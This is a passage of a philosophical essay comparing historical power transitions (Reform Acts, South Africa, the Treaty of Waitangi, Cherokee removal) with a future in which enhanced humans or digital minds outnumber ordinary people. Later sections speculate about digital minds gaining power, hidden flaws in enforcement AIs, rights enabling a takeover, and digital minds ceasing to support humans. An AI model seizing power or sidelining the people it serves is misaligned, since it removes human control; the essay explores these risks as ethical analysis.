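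Many landowners' legal right to their land was stronger than their moral right. The Natives Land Act of 1913 initially left black South Africans, who were most of the population, only about 7% of the country's land. The final constitution let people reclaim land that they or their ancestors had lost under racial laws after June 1913, but not land lost earlier, and most white farmers kept their farms.

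The settlement also took legal rights away from people with a strong moral claim. People who fully confessed to politically motivated crimes could receive amnesty, which barred their victims from suing them. The police had fatally injured the activist Steve Biko in custody in 1977. His widow and others challenged the amnesty, but the Constitutional Court ruled against them in 1996. The judges accepted that the families were losing something important, but thought there might have been no peaceful settlement without amnesty. As with apprenticeship, the victims bore some of the burden of reform.

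Even with these concessions, political violence killed about 14,000 people in South Africa between 1990 and 1994. The country avoided a civil war, but its transition was not orderly in Agar's sense.

### Who can hold the winners to their promises?

People who give up power usually want something in return, often a promise about how the new rulers will behave. But once the new rulers have power, they may no longer need to keep that promise. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich already hold power and have the same problem when they make promises to the poor, who won't believe a promise that the rich can break as soon as the threat of revolution has passed.

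The vote solves this problem only if nobody can take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that nobody can, but they also describe a reversal in France. France introduced universal male suffrage after its revolution of 1848, and in 1850 a conservative assembly took the vote away from 2.8 million men. Louis Napoleon seized power the next year. The danger of revolution had receded, and the reform had not lasted long enough for anyone to take it for granted.

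People may have good reason to trust a right only after they have used it. In *Ballot or Bullet*, Marcucci, Rohner and Saia (2023) studied unrest in 184 English and Welsh boroughs after Parliament roughly doubled the electorate in 1867. They estimate that the reform cut the monthly risk of unrest by over twelve percentage points, or about half. But unrest fell only with the 1868 election, when the new voters could first vote. The study covers two years, so it can't show whether the decline lasted.

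Ordinary persons would begin a transition like the British landowners, with power they could share, but might end it like the poor. If nine citizens in ten were enhanced and could run the country without ordinary persons' work or taxes, ordinary persons would have little to bargain with. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a group that can never threaten the rulers gets neither money nor the vote. White South Africans could rely on their guarantees partly because the new government still needed them, but an enhanced majority might not need ordinary persons for long.

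Women's suffrage gives some reason to think the model is too pessimistic. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute it mostly to changing attitudes towards women, and doubt that fear of revolution explains it, even though British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines. People can give up power because they come to believe they should, and post-persons might keep a promise for the same reason, even if nobody could force them to.

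But women could argue that they were the equals of the men who already voted. The driver could make the same argument only if the enhanced accepted him as their equal.

### Becoming equal and ceasing to be equal

All three reforms made people more equal, whereas a transition to a society with post-persons would make them less equal, and this is the most important difference between them. The people who lost power in the reforms lost a position above others but did not fall below them. After 1832 a borough patron no longer controlled members of parliament, but he could still vote. A former slave owner was as free as the people he had enslaved, and usually much richer. De Klerk had the same vote as Mandela.

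If Agar is right about what a higher status would mean, the driver would have a lower status than others. He also could not rely on the principle behind the transition to protect him if post-persons justified the change by saying that some beings count for more than others. In South Africa, the principle was that all citizens have equal rights. It protected white South Africans too, and they could cite it in court against the new government.

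The evidence from these reforms is a poor guide to how the losers from enhancement would fare, because it shows how people behave when they lose privileges, and the driver would be losing protection. A supporter of enhancement might argue that recognising a real difference in status is as just as abolishing a false one. That may be right if the difference is real, but it would not make the evidence a better guide.

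South Africa has also moved in the other direction. When four British colonies united to form the country in 1910, the Cape let men of any race vote if they met property and education requirements, while the former Boer republics let only white men vote. As part of the bargain, the new constitution protected the Cape's black and mixed-race voters by requiring a two-thirds vote of both houses of Parliament, sitting together, to remove them from the electoral roll because of their race.

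In 1936 South Africa's parliament had the two-thirds majority it needed to move the Cape's black voters to a separate roll, from which they could elect three white members. In 1951 the National Party government tried to take mixed-race voters, whom the law called Coloured, off the common roll without a two-thirds majority, and the courts stopped it. The government then enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89, filled it with supporters, and in 1956 got the majority it needed. The British prime minister, Earl Grey, had used a similar method in 1832, when he overcame the House of Lords' opposition to the Reform Bill by threatening to have new peers created who would vote for it.

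## What happened when stronger newcomers promised to respect existing rights?

The landowners, slave owners and white South Africans who agreed to those reforms gave up privileges they held at other people's expense. The bus driver's position is more like that of a people whose country fills up with newcomers. He already lives there, his entitlements are rightly his, and the newcomers are few at first but eventually become stronger than he is. Britain and the United States signed treaties with such peoples, promising to respect their land.

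The settlers had more money and weapons than the people they displaced, and eventually far greater numbers. Many of them also falsely believed that they belonged to a superior race. Their conduct bears on Sparrow's question of how a stronger group is likely to behave, and it is better evidence than the treatment of animals, because the weaker side could argue about the promises and go to court over them. It is no evidence of what post-persons would be entitled to do, because the settlers did not have a higher moral status than the people they displaced.

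### Two versions of a treaty

In 1840 about 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand among perhaps 80,000 Māori. On 6 February William Hobson, a naval captain, signed a treaty for Queen Victoria with a group of Māori chiefs at Waitangi. The Waitangi Tribunal's *English text* opens with Britain's reasons, including "the rapid extension of Emigration both from Europe and Australia", so the British knew that the balance of numbers was about to change.

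In the English version, the chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" to the Queen. She guarantees them "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their lands, forests and fisheries for as long as they wish to keep them, but they must offer any land they sell to her government. She also grants them the rights of British subjects.

Most chiefs did not sign that version. According to Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, only 39 did, and most of the others signed a Māori text that differs on the central point. In the Māori text, the chiefs give the Queen *kawanatanga*, a Māori adaptation of "governance". Māori knew the word from the Bible and from the governor of New South Wales, according to NZHistory. The Queen promises to protect the chiefs' *tino rangatiratanga*, which the scholar Hugh Kawharu translated as the "unqualified exercise" of their chieftainship over their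 lands, villages and treasures. Kawharu noted that the signatories could not have understood government in the sense of sovereignty, because they had no experience of anything like it.

A chief could reasonably conclude that the Queen would control her unruly subjects and leave him to run his affairs. Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki* reports that those explaining the treaty played down the transfer of authority and emphasised a personal relationship with the Queen. The missionary William Colenso feared that the chiefs did not understand what they were signing. 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024) reports that in 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, the commission that hears claims under the treaty, concluded that Māori had never ceded sovereignty.

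### From guarantee to confiscation

By 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori by about 59,000 to 56,000. The settler population had doubled roughly every four years, while imported diseases had killed many Māori. That year several tribes chose a king, Pōtatau Te Wherowhero of Waikato, partly to stop further land sales. They were exercising the chieftainship the Queen had promised to protect in the treaty's Māori text, but under the English text they were challenging her sovereignty.

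In July 1863 the governor, George Grey, sent an army into the Waikato. He warned that anyone who fought against it would forfeit the treaty's guarantee of their land, so on his account taking that land would not violate an entitlement. Parliament then let the government confiscate land in any district where the government judged that a tribe had rebelled, even from people who had not fought. In the Waikato the government took about 1.2 million acres. In 1995 the Crown, meaning the New Zealand state, admitted that it had acted unjustly and had unfairly labelled the Waikato people rebels.

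Settlers got much more land through new institutions than through war. From 1865 the Native Land Court replaced shared customary ownership with titles in the names of a few individuals, who could sell without the rest of the tribe's agreement. Going to court was expensive, and families often sold land to pay the costs. Māori owned about 80% of the North Island in 1860 and little more than a quarter by 1910. Like the driver's nightly contract, the system applied to everyone who used it but suited the people who designed it.

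The vote gave Māori little protection. The rules of 1852 required voters to hold property individually, which excluded most Māori because they held land in common. In 1867 Parliament created four Māori seats, although the Māori share of the population would have justified about fifteen.

### The judge and the treaty

In 1877 Wiremu Parata, a chief of the Ngāti Toa tribe, took the Bishop of Wellington to court over land at Porirua that Ngāti Toa had given the Anglican church for a school. The Ministry for Culture and Heritage's *Chief Justice declares treaty 'worthless' and a 'simple nullity'* (2020) recounts that the church never built the school but later received a Crown grant to the land. Chief Justice James Prendergast ruled that the courts could not consider claims based on native title. He thought Māori had lacked any political body capable of ceding sovereignty, so the Treaty of Waitangi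 was "a simple nullity" as a cession of sovereignty. He said the government had to be "the sole arbiter of its own justice" in dealing with native property.

Prendergast had been that government's attorney-general from 1865 to 1875, according to NZHistory's *The Chief Justice declares that the Treaty of Waitangi is worthless*. Morris argues in *James Prendergast and the Treaty of Waitangi* that modern critics have demonised him and overlooked how typical he was of his time. That may be fair to Prendergast, but it makes the case more worrying, because if his views were ordinary, the settlers could have appointed someone else and got much the same ruling.

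In a series of decisions between 1901 and 1903, the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, took Māori rights more seriously than New Zealand's judges did. drhsinghnz's *The Clash Over Māori Rights* describes the furious response from New Zealand's Court of Appeal and government. In 1909 New Zealand's parliament passed a law that stopped Māori from enforcing customary title against the Crown.

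### What the promise is worth now

Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975, after generations of Māori petitions and protests. According to Te Ao Māori News' *ACT policy promises to end Waitangi Tribunal's contemporary powers* (2026), the Tribunal could at first examine only new breaches of the treaty, but ten years later Parliament allowed it to examine breaches dating back to 1840. By law it must decide issues raised by the differences between the treaty's two texts. But it is not a court, and in most cases it can only make recommendations, as doc.surf's *Waitangi Tribunal* notes.

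The government negotiates settlements of historical claims with each group through an office called Te Tari Whakatau. The office's *Annual Report 2024/25* counts 101 signed deeds by March 2025, about two-thirds of the expected total. The New Zealand Treasury's *Vote Tari Whakatau* sets aside $1.4 billion for settlements over four years, about $65 a year for each New Zealander. One group of Whanganui tribes is receiving $30 million, a further $15.5 million for cultural revival, and 27 significant sites, according to the National Party's *Crown settles with Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui*. Ngāpuhi, the largest tribe, has still not settled. Te Tari Whakatau's *12-Month Progress Report* (2026) records that one Ngāpuhi group agreed on terms of negotiation only in December 2025.

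The Crown returns land from surplus public property. Most of the rest now has private owners, who could appeal to Waldron's argument that changed circumstances can supersede an old injustice.

Signing a settlement doesn't guarantee delivery either. Te Ao Māori News' *New report reveals more than 2500 Treaty settlements not yet triggered* (2024) describes the first full check in thirty years, which covered 14,637 commitments. Government agencies had completed 44% of them and were on track with another 33%. They had run into problems with 5%, or about 730, and the remaining 18% were not yet due. This is a respectable record for promises that Māori could not have forced the government to make. It suggests that a stronger group can come to recognise an old wrong and pay something for it, though in this case the payment came more than a century late and was worth a small fraction of what the group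 took.

The Tribunal's future is now in doubt. *Waitangi Tribunal Calls for Immediate Halt to Treaty Clause Reforms* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Tribunal recommended that the government immediately pause its rewriting of treaty references in legislation. These references matter because New Zealand courts have mostly enforced the treaty through statutes that mention it. The government refused in August. The responsible minister, Paul Goldsmith, said the Tribunal tended "to always say everything we've done is wrong", according to Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty clause review* (2026). By September, three new bills were aimed at treaty references.

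The November 2026 election left the governing coalition one seat short of a majority. Tahana (2026), in *A lot now weighs on a few shoulders*, notes that two of the coalition's three parties, ACT and New Zealand First, want to abolish the Waitangi Tribunal. ACT's *Finish the settlements, wind up the Waitangi Tribunal* proposes completing the historical claims first. The coalition needs the support of the centrist Opportunity Party, whose only Māori member of parliament opposes abolition. The parties were still negotiating on 1 December.

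ACT's leader, David Seymour, argues that the elected government, not the Tribunal, should decide public policy. Most democrats would agree with him about ordinary policy. But a promise to a minority is mainly useful when the majority wants to do something the promise forbids. If the majority can decide what the promise means, it gives the minority very little protection.

### A court victory that changed nothing

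The United States gave the Cherokee a plainer guarantee in the Treaty of Holston (1791), promising them all the land they had not ceded. The Cherokee also met many of the standards white Americans used to judge whether a people was civilised. By 1828 they had their own script, a written constitution and a newspaper. But settlers in Georgia wanted Cherokee land, prospectors soon found gold on it, and the state declared that its own laws applied there.

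One of those laws required white people living among the Cherokee to hold a state licence. Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, refused to get one, and a Georgia court sentenced him to four years' hard labour. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Cherokee nation was a distinct community in which Georgia's laws had no force. All the judges were white Americans, so judges from the stronger side sometimes uphold the weaker side's entitlements.

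Georgia ignored the ruling. It kept Worcester in prison until January 1833, when the governor released him after he gave up his legal fight. It also distributed Cherokee land to white Georgians by lottery. President Andrew Jackson wrote that the decision had "fell still born", though he probably never made the famous remark that Chief Justice John Marshall should enforce it himself. The Court's order was directed at Georgia and didn't require Jackson to act. He wanted the Cherokee to leave, and he didn't step in to protect them.

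In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without their government's authority, signed a treaty giving up the whole homeland for $5 million and land in the West. The Cherokee principal chief, John Ross, organised a protest petition with more than 15,000 names, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a one-vote margin. This allowed the US government to say that the Cherokee had agreed to leave. In 1838 soldiers began forcing out about 16,000 people, and perhaps 4,000 died in camps or on the journey.

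### Slaughter or slavery

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi describe how the "genetic genocide" Annas feared might begin. They argue that human rights are based on membership of a single species. They think cloning would lead people to try to make "better" children by altering genes, which, if it succeeded, would eventually produce a new species or subspecies. Ordinary humans might expect these posthumans to enslave or slaughter them, and so kill the posthumans first. The lawyers therefore call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

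Annas and colleagues propose a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Member countries would outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with embryos, eggs or sperm with intentional heritable genetic changes. No country could opt out of particular clauses, and both acts would become international crimes. Annas and colleagues think that only a body representing everyone on Earth should decide whether to alter the species, and that anyone who wants to do so should have to prove it safe. They dismiss the hope that everyone could get the same enhancements, because at the time fewer than one person in ten had access to modern medical care.

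Their evidence for the prediction is thin. They rely on the biologist Lee Silver, who predicted a split between the "GenRich" and the "naturals", and on Nancy Kress's novels. In her *Beggars in Spain*, it is mostly ordinary people who persecute the enhanced.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that enhancement would more likely produce a continuum of people than two separate species. He also pointed out that the tallest 90% of the population could already band together to kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. This is a good objection to the idea that people will dominate others whenever they can. But the settlers, unlike tall people, had their own government, a use for the other group's land, and a theory that they deserved to win. Bostrom's reply is therefore weaker if enhanced people come to live, marry and do business mainly with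 one another than if they remain scattered among ordinary families.

Shared ancestry also protects people less than the prediction implies. In 1835 about 900 Māori from Taranaki landed on the Chatham Islands, killed around 300 of the roughly 1,700 Moriori there, and enslaved the rest, although the two peoples had common ancestors only a few centuries earlier. Slaughter and slavery therefore happen even without a new species. They are also not the only danger, since British settlers took most of New Zealand without trying to exterminate or enslave Māori. A treaty against genocide might not cover that kind of loss.

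Another gap in the proposed convention is that it would let an adult engineer have a brain implant that made her far cleverer than the driver, even though it would forbid a heritable change that spared a child a fatal disease. Many countries already ban heritable changes. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention of 1997, which *Heritable human genome editing* discusses, forbids them in the European countries that have ratified it. Gregory Stock, whom Annas and colleagues cite as an opponent, therefore goes too far in arguing that such a treaty would be unenforceable because every country would gain by breaking it and capturing the market. But a ban can fail even if only a few people break it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and he later went to prison.

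Those twins are another reason to be careful with the language of weapons and bioterrorism. They did not choose to have edited genes, and they have the same rights as any other children. Annas and colleagues worry in their draft that modified children might lose their human rights. People who had learned to see such children as the start of a genocide would be more likely to take those rights away.

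### Which failures could recur?

The chiefs at Waitangi agreed to a word without being able to know what the other side meant by it. Ordinary persons might do the same if a charter promised that nobody would sacrifice them "without serious need", since post-persons might count needs that ordinary persons had never imagined. If Agar is right that ordinary persons can't understand what a higher status rests on, no translator could fully explain the term to them. Their one advantage over the chiefs would be that they could write the first draft in their own language while they still held most of the power.

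The judges might also come from the stronger side. If enhanced lawyers were much better at law, they would soon fill the highest courts, and choosing them on merit would look fair. They might be honest and still find it obvious, as Prendergast did, that the other side had never been able to make a binding agreement. *Worcester* gives reason to hope that some judges would do better, but a ruling in the driver's favour would help him only if enhanced officials obeyed it.

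The failure most likely to recur is that guarantees weaken as the balance of power shifts. New Zealand's settlers became a majority within eighteen years of the Treaty of Waitangi. Enhancement before birth would spread more slowly. In a country where annual births equal about 1.2% of the population, half the people would be enhanced after around forty years, even if every child were enhanced from now on. If adults could enhance themselves, enhanced people might become a majority much sooner, and a small enhanced minority might dominate the economy before then.

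Hōne Heke, the first chief to sign the Treaty of Waitangi, soon decided that he had lost too much authority under it. In 1844 and 1845 he and his allies cut down the British flagstaff at Kororāreka four times, and they held out for ten months in the war that followed. In 1846, when Māori still greatly outnumbered settlers, Governor George Grey pardoned Heke and took none of his land, but in 1863 Grey invaded the Waikato.

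## What changes if the newcomers are digital minds?

Settlers in New Zealand took eighteen years to outnumber Māori, and enhancement before birth would take about forty years to produce a majority. But if a program and each of its copies made one new copy a day, they would outnumber a country of ten million people on the twenty-fourth day, provided somebody supplied enough computers. If the copies were conscious and could be harmed, each might have a claim to some of the country's resources, and perhaps to a vote.

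In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that many moral rules suit beings who can live only so long, feel only so much joy and have only so many children. Equal treatment works well among such beings but may work badly if one party can make a million copies of itself. The driver could therefore lose a great deal to digital minds even if none of them had a higher moral status than he does.

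*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical. Current AI systems could matter morally, but only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' conditions in some non-obvious way.

### Super-beneficiaries and super-patients

Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a super-patient as a being with superhuman moral status. If the same amount of electricity would give the driver a pleasant evening and a digital mind a pleasant month, the digital mind is a super-beneficiary. If it would give them equally pleasant evenings but the digital mind's evening would matter more morally, the digital mind is a super-patient.

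Super-patients are possible only if something can have a higher moral status than a person, which Buchanan doubts, so Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on super-beneficiaries. Nozick had imagined an extreme one, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism, which seemed to require everyone to sacrifice themselves for the monster's enormous happiness. Shulman and Bostrom reply that most other theories have a milder version of the problem. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill the driver for a digital mind's benefit may still think that public money should go where the need is greatest or where it does the most good.

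Their main example concerns the energy needed to sustain a life. Suppose the energy that keeps one human being alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving them 120 months of life between them. If a month of life matters equally whoever lives it, officials who are short of energy have a powerful reason to favour the digital minds.

David Mathers objects, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would be so cheap to run. As a rough calculation, if a person in a rich country accounts for about 5 kilowatts of energy use, counting heating, transport and industry, a digital mind would have to run on a 120th of that, or about 40 watts. This is physically possible, since a human brain uses about 20 watts, but a single leading AI chip now draws more than 400 watts, so their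 example depends on much better hardware.

Digital minds might also think faster. Computer circuits switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think humanlike minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human brains. At a thousand times human speed, a digital mind would experience a year in less than nine hours. Running a mind faster takes more hardware, at first roughly in proportion, so it doesn't necessarily produce more life from the same energy. But it lets one mind use resources that would otherwise have supported many. The energy in the example could give a single digital mind ten years of experience in one calendar year. Even people who see no reason to create new lives would have to take that mind's claim to the energy seriously, because the mind already exists.

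A digital mind might also get more happiness out of each year. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave animals more intense pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve those chances as much. Designers could build minds with pleasures as intense as the worst human pains, and without the boredom that makes a tenth slice of cake worse than the first. Mathers replies that a mind that never got bored might repeat one pleasure forever, which many people would consider a poor life.

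He also points out that the paper's treatment of copying confuses a large population with a super-beneficiary. A population can have a large total claim even if none of its members is a super-beneficiary, just as a hundred bus drivers need more food than one, though none of them gets more happiness from the same meal. Still, it may not matter much to the driver whether he loses out to one extraordinary mind or to a hundred million ordinary ones.

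### A smaller share with the same rights

Suppose machines do most jobs, and the government pays each of the country's ten million people £10,000 a year, just enough to live on, at a total cost of £100 billion. Then 90 million digital minds become citizens. If the government divides the same fund equally, everyone gets £1,000. A human can't live on that, but a digital mind needs only about £83 if its living costs are 120 times lower. If the government instead spends the money to support as much life as possible, humans get nothing. They can't make up the difference by working, because firms can copy digital workers until wages fall to the cost of running one.

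After digital minds join the society, an ordinary person still has his house and his vote. He had a right to a fair share, and he may still be getting one even if he now gets less, because a fair share gets smaller when more beings have a claim to it, as in Sandler's account of enhanced humans.

Mathers thinks this result is easy to avoid. Many countries pay disabled people extra benefits because they have greater needs, and few people call that unfair to everyone else. By the same reasoning, the government could pay the driver £10,000 and each digital mind £83. The total would be about £107.5 billion, which the country could probably afford. But if the digital population doubled four more times, its cost would grow from £7.5 billion to £120 billion. Paying people according to need would protect the driver only if somebody limited the copying. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) agree in *Propositions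 Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction in the short run.

A more recent argument gives the driver some protection against super-beneficiaries but less against large numbers. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from Rawls's view that a person is anyone capable of a sense of justice and of forming a conception of a good life. They argue that software could have both capacities without being able to feel anything, and would then be a person with the same moral status as a human being. They don't think any current system qualifies. On Rawls's view, the state gives citizens rights, opportunities and income without measuring how much each would enjoy them, so a claim doesn't grow with the "psychological intensity" of the wants behind it. A digital mind capable of tremendous bliss would therefore have no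 stronger claim than the driver, though a billion digital persons would still have a billion claims.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't conclude that all persons should live under identical rules. Digital persons would differ from human persons in what keeps them in existence, what makes them the same individual over time, and why they would cooperate. They could therefore be the equals of human persons and still live under different laws. Those laws could include special rules about copying, though Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't specify them.

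### Making voters

Suppose the country holds a referendum on the nightly contract, and its ten million voters reject it by six million to four million. A company that profits from the contract then creates just over two million digital citizens who like it, and asks for another vote. Running them for a year costs about £170 million, or £83 each. South Africa's government packed its Senate in much the same way, but it could hardly have created a new electorate.

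Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a country must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds, though both options have drawbacks.

A country could change the voting rule to exclude digital minds altogether. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes what this would mean for Emma, an imaginary AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She has to follow society's rules, but she can't vote, own property or make binding contracts, and the company that built her doesn't let her form political opinions because it fears annoying customers. If the driver deserves a vote because he must obey the law, Emma seems to deserve one too.

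Shulman and Bostrom suggest a less drastic change, under which anyone who made copies would have to share a vote with them. If a mind made 99 copies, each of the hundred would have a hundredth of a vote, so the company would gain nothing by copying its supporters. This seems fair on the day of the copying, when all hundred think alike, but ten years later they may have different jobs, friends and opinions, and each will be as subject to the law as anyone with a whole vote.

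Regulating creation avoids this unfairness, since a mind that was never created can't be wronged by having no vote. But it restricts the freedom of existing digital minds to reproduce, and a government that did this to human couples would seriously wrong them. Shulman and Bostrom answer by imagining that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Countries would surely limit how often anyone used it, perhaps by requiring parents to deposit enough money to support each child or by issuing a fixed number of permits.

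The deposit would protect the welfare budget but not the referendum, because a rich company could pay it for two million loyal voters. A quota would deal with both problems if everybody obeyed it. In case some didn't, Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegally produced copies. This would remove the reward for breaking the law, but it would penalize the copies for a crime somebody else committed.

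### How many is one mind?

These rules all assume that officials can count digital minds. Schwitzgebel describes a "fission-fusion monster", a being that can split into a hundred copies whenever it likes and later merge, wholly or partly, into one. He thinks there may be no correct answer to whether it deserves the consideration due to one person, a hundred people or some number in between. If the government paid benefits to each separate mind, this being could split before a payment to collect a hundred benefits, then merge again.

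He suggests that such a being might count as one for some purposes and as more for others. That seems workable for votes, because a country could give the monster one vote however often it split. But if all hundred copies are suffering when an official decides whether to help, it would be callous to treat them as a single patient just because they plan to merge later. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, so on their view the hundred copies would suffer a hundred times as much as one.

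*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* looks for observable traits that make a system seem to matter morally, because it is easier to tell which systems have those traits than which ones really matter. The traits may help forecast how many systems people will care about, but a government that gave votes to systems with those traits would reward companies for making software look human.

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's proposals are too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were updating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that its basic concepts would no longer fit. Schwitzgebel's monster is good evidence for this, because "Everyone has the right to life" is clear only when it is clear who "everyone" is.

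### Sharing almost everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian who cares only about total well-being should think the third option about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it might also be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

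How much humans would gain from this bargain depends heavily on when it takes effect. If they accepted 0.01% of today's world output, each would get less than $2 a year. The economy would have to grow ten-thousandfold before their share was worth as much as everything the world produces now. Even then, Mathers thinks the 90% figure needs more support. It seems to rest on the assumption that a very rich person gains little from becoming richer, but Bostrom himself has suggested elsewhere that future technology might provide expensive new ways to live much better.

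A theory that gave priority to worse-off groups could support a split like this one. Suppose digital minds turn resources into well-being 10,000 times as efficiently as humans, and each group's contribution to the general good is the square root of its total well-being. Further gains to a group then count for less the better off it already is. If humans get a share *h* and digital minds get the rest, the total is √*h* + √(10,000(1 − *h*)), which is greatest when *h* is almost exactly 0.01%. But if the formula used logarithms instead of square roots, each group should get half. Nobody has shown which formula is right, or why humans and digital minds should count as two groups rather than one or many.

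In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares and admit that the case for the larger ones is weaker. They think everybody should at least have access to a "fantastically good life". Perhaps each person should also have a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, or about 0.0008% in total for the eight billion people now alive, and perhaps present-day humanity should control 10%. Because 10% is more than 10,000 times 0.0008%, their proposals leave a great deal to negotiate.

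### Who would keep the bargain?

Bostrom and Shulman recognise that any such bargain could collapse once digital minds were stronger. The risk is greater if digital minds also run much faster than humans. Suppose a country has a revolution or a ruinous war once a century on average. If digital politics ran a thousand times faster, there would be one about every five weeks, and a person would have to survive 800 of them to reach the age of eighty. They conclude that humans would need an extraordinarily stable peace.

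One proposal is the "treaty bot", an AI built to enforce an agreement. Two sides that distrusted each other could build one together so that both understood how it worked. But the more capable side might hide a flaw in it that the other couldn't find. To avoid this, the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side could inspect it, as if the Māori chiefs had written the Treaty of Waitangi. This approach would fail if ordinary people couldn't build a good enough bot.

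Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement, including human property and privileges. That would solve the enforcement problem by making the stronger side want to keep its promise. But it would be disturbing to choose someone's political loyalties before she existed. If post-persons altered the driver's grandchildren before birth to make them gladly accept a lower place in society, he would not take their contentment as proof that the arrangement was fair.

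Shulman and Bostrom reply that a child has a natural starting point that her parents can leave alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so they might as well choose good ones. An engineered child might also have buried desires that conflict with the added ones, while a carefully designed digital mind need not. This is a fair answer to the charge of interference, but it doesn't show that programmers may choose whatever suits them. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin (2024) describe the worry that a world of conscious, sophisticated minds who enthusiastically served humans would be a kind of moral tragedy. They add that it is hard to explain exactly what would be wrong if the servants were truly happy.

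Bostrom and Shulman doubt that consent is enough. They warn that one unusually obedient mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to their treatment. They therefore advise against making minds that would probably lead wretched lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist. By this standard, it could be acceptable to create minds that respected the driver's pension while pursuing their own lives, but not minds that existed only to pay for it.

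They also argue that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Mathers notices that a government could accept the rule about what minds are made of and still give digital minds nothing, on the grounds that only biological brains are conscious.

Unlike earlier victims of unjust transitions, digital minds could be compensated even after they stop running. Bostrom and Shulman think society may owe compensation to early AIs that it restricts for public safety, and they recommend saving copies so that it can be provided later. Britain could never compensate an enslaved person who died in 1830, but a future society might be able to restart a stored mind and give it the life it should have had, though this would not excuse mistreating it in the first place.

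*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving digital people rights to own property, make contracts and sue human beings who harm them. It also suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, because an owner could otherwise delete an unhappy worker and reload an earlier copy that hadn't yet complained. But it warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. This is a real difficulty because the property rights that protect Emma from exploitation would also let her descendants buy the driver's street.

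### What do experts expect?

In February and March 2025, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked 67 people when digital minds might arrive and what would follow (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

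In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median participant thought there was a 90% chance that digital minds were possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took the idea seriously. Answers varied a lot between groups. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50% among researchers on digital minds and 15% among forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters, too few to support a firm conclusion.

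Participants then supposed that developers had created a digital mind by 2040 using machine learning. The median estimate was that digital minds would match the total welfare capacity of a billion humans after five more years, though some participants thought it would take centuries. Most doubted that super-beneficiaries, minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, would matter much at first. The median participant expected them to account for 7.5% of digital welfare after ten years. If these forecasts are right, the number of digital minds should initially be a greater concern than super-beneficiaries.

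Setting aside whether anyone could enforce it, most participants favoured a ban on creating digital minds until 2040, and only eight of the 65 who answered thought a ban would be bad. A ban would give countries time to write rules on copying and voting. But computers would keep improving during the ban, so when it ended, developers might be able to create billions of minds at once instead of thousands.

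### Could humanity choose to be replaced?

People might give digital minds power, so that they never have to seize it. Suppose companies sell digital companions that want lives of their own, because customers find willing servants a little unsettling. People become fond of them and start to see owning them as slavery. Parliament frees them, then lets them keep their wages, and a generation later lets them vote. Each of these reforms might have been just, but by the time digital minds can vote, they outnumber human beings and own most of the economy.

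In Caviola and Saad's survey, participants' median guesses were that ten years after the first digital mind, half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for such minds, but only 30% would support civil rights for them. Support could rise, as it did for wider voting rights after 1832, and digital minds could argue for themselves far better than animals can.

Digital minds might then decide that supporting human beings takes too many resources, even if they shared exactly the values people have now. Suppose a small group of people needed a trillion dollars each to live decently. Most governments would help them up to a point, and many voters would quietly hope that the group had few children. Digital minds could come to see the driver's family that way without hating anyone. But they might keep supporting human beings out of gratitude, affection or respect for the law, as people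 look after elderly parents without asking whether the money would produce more happiness elsewhere.

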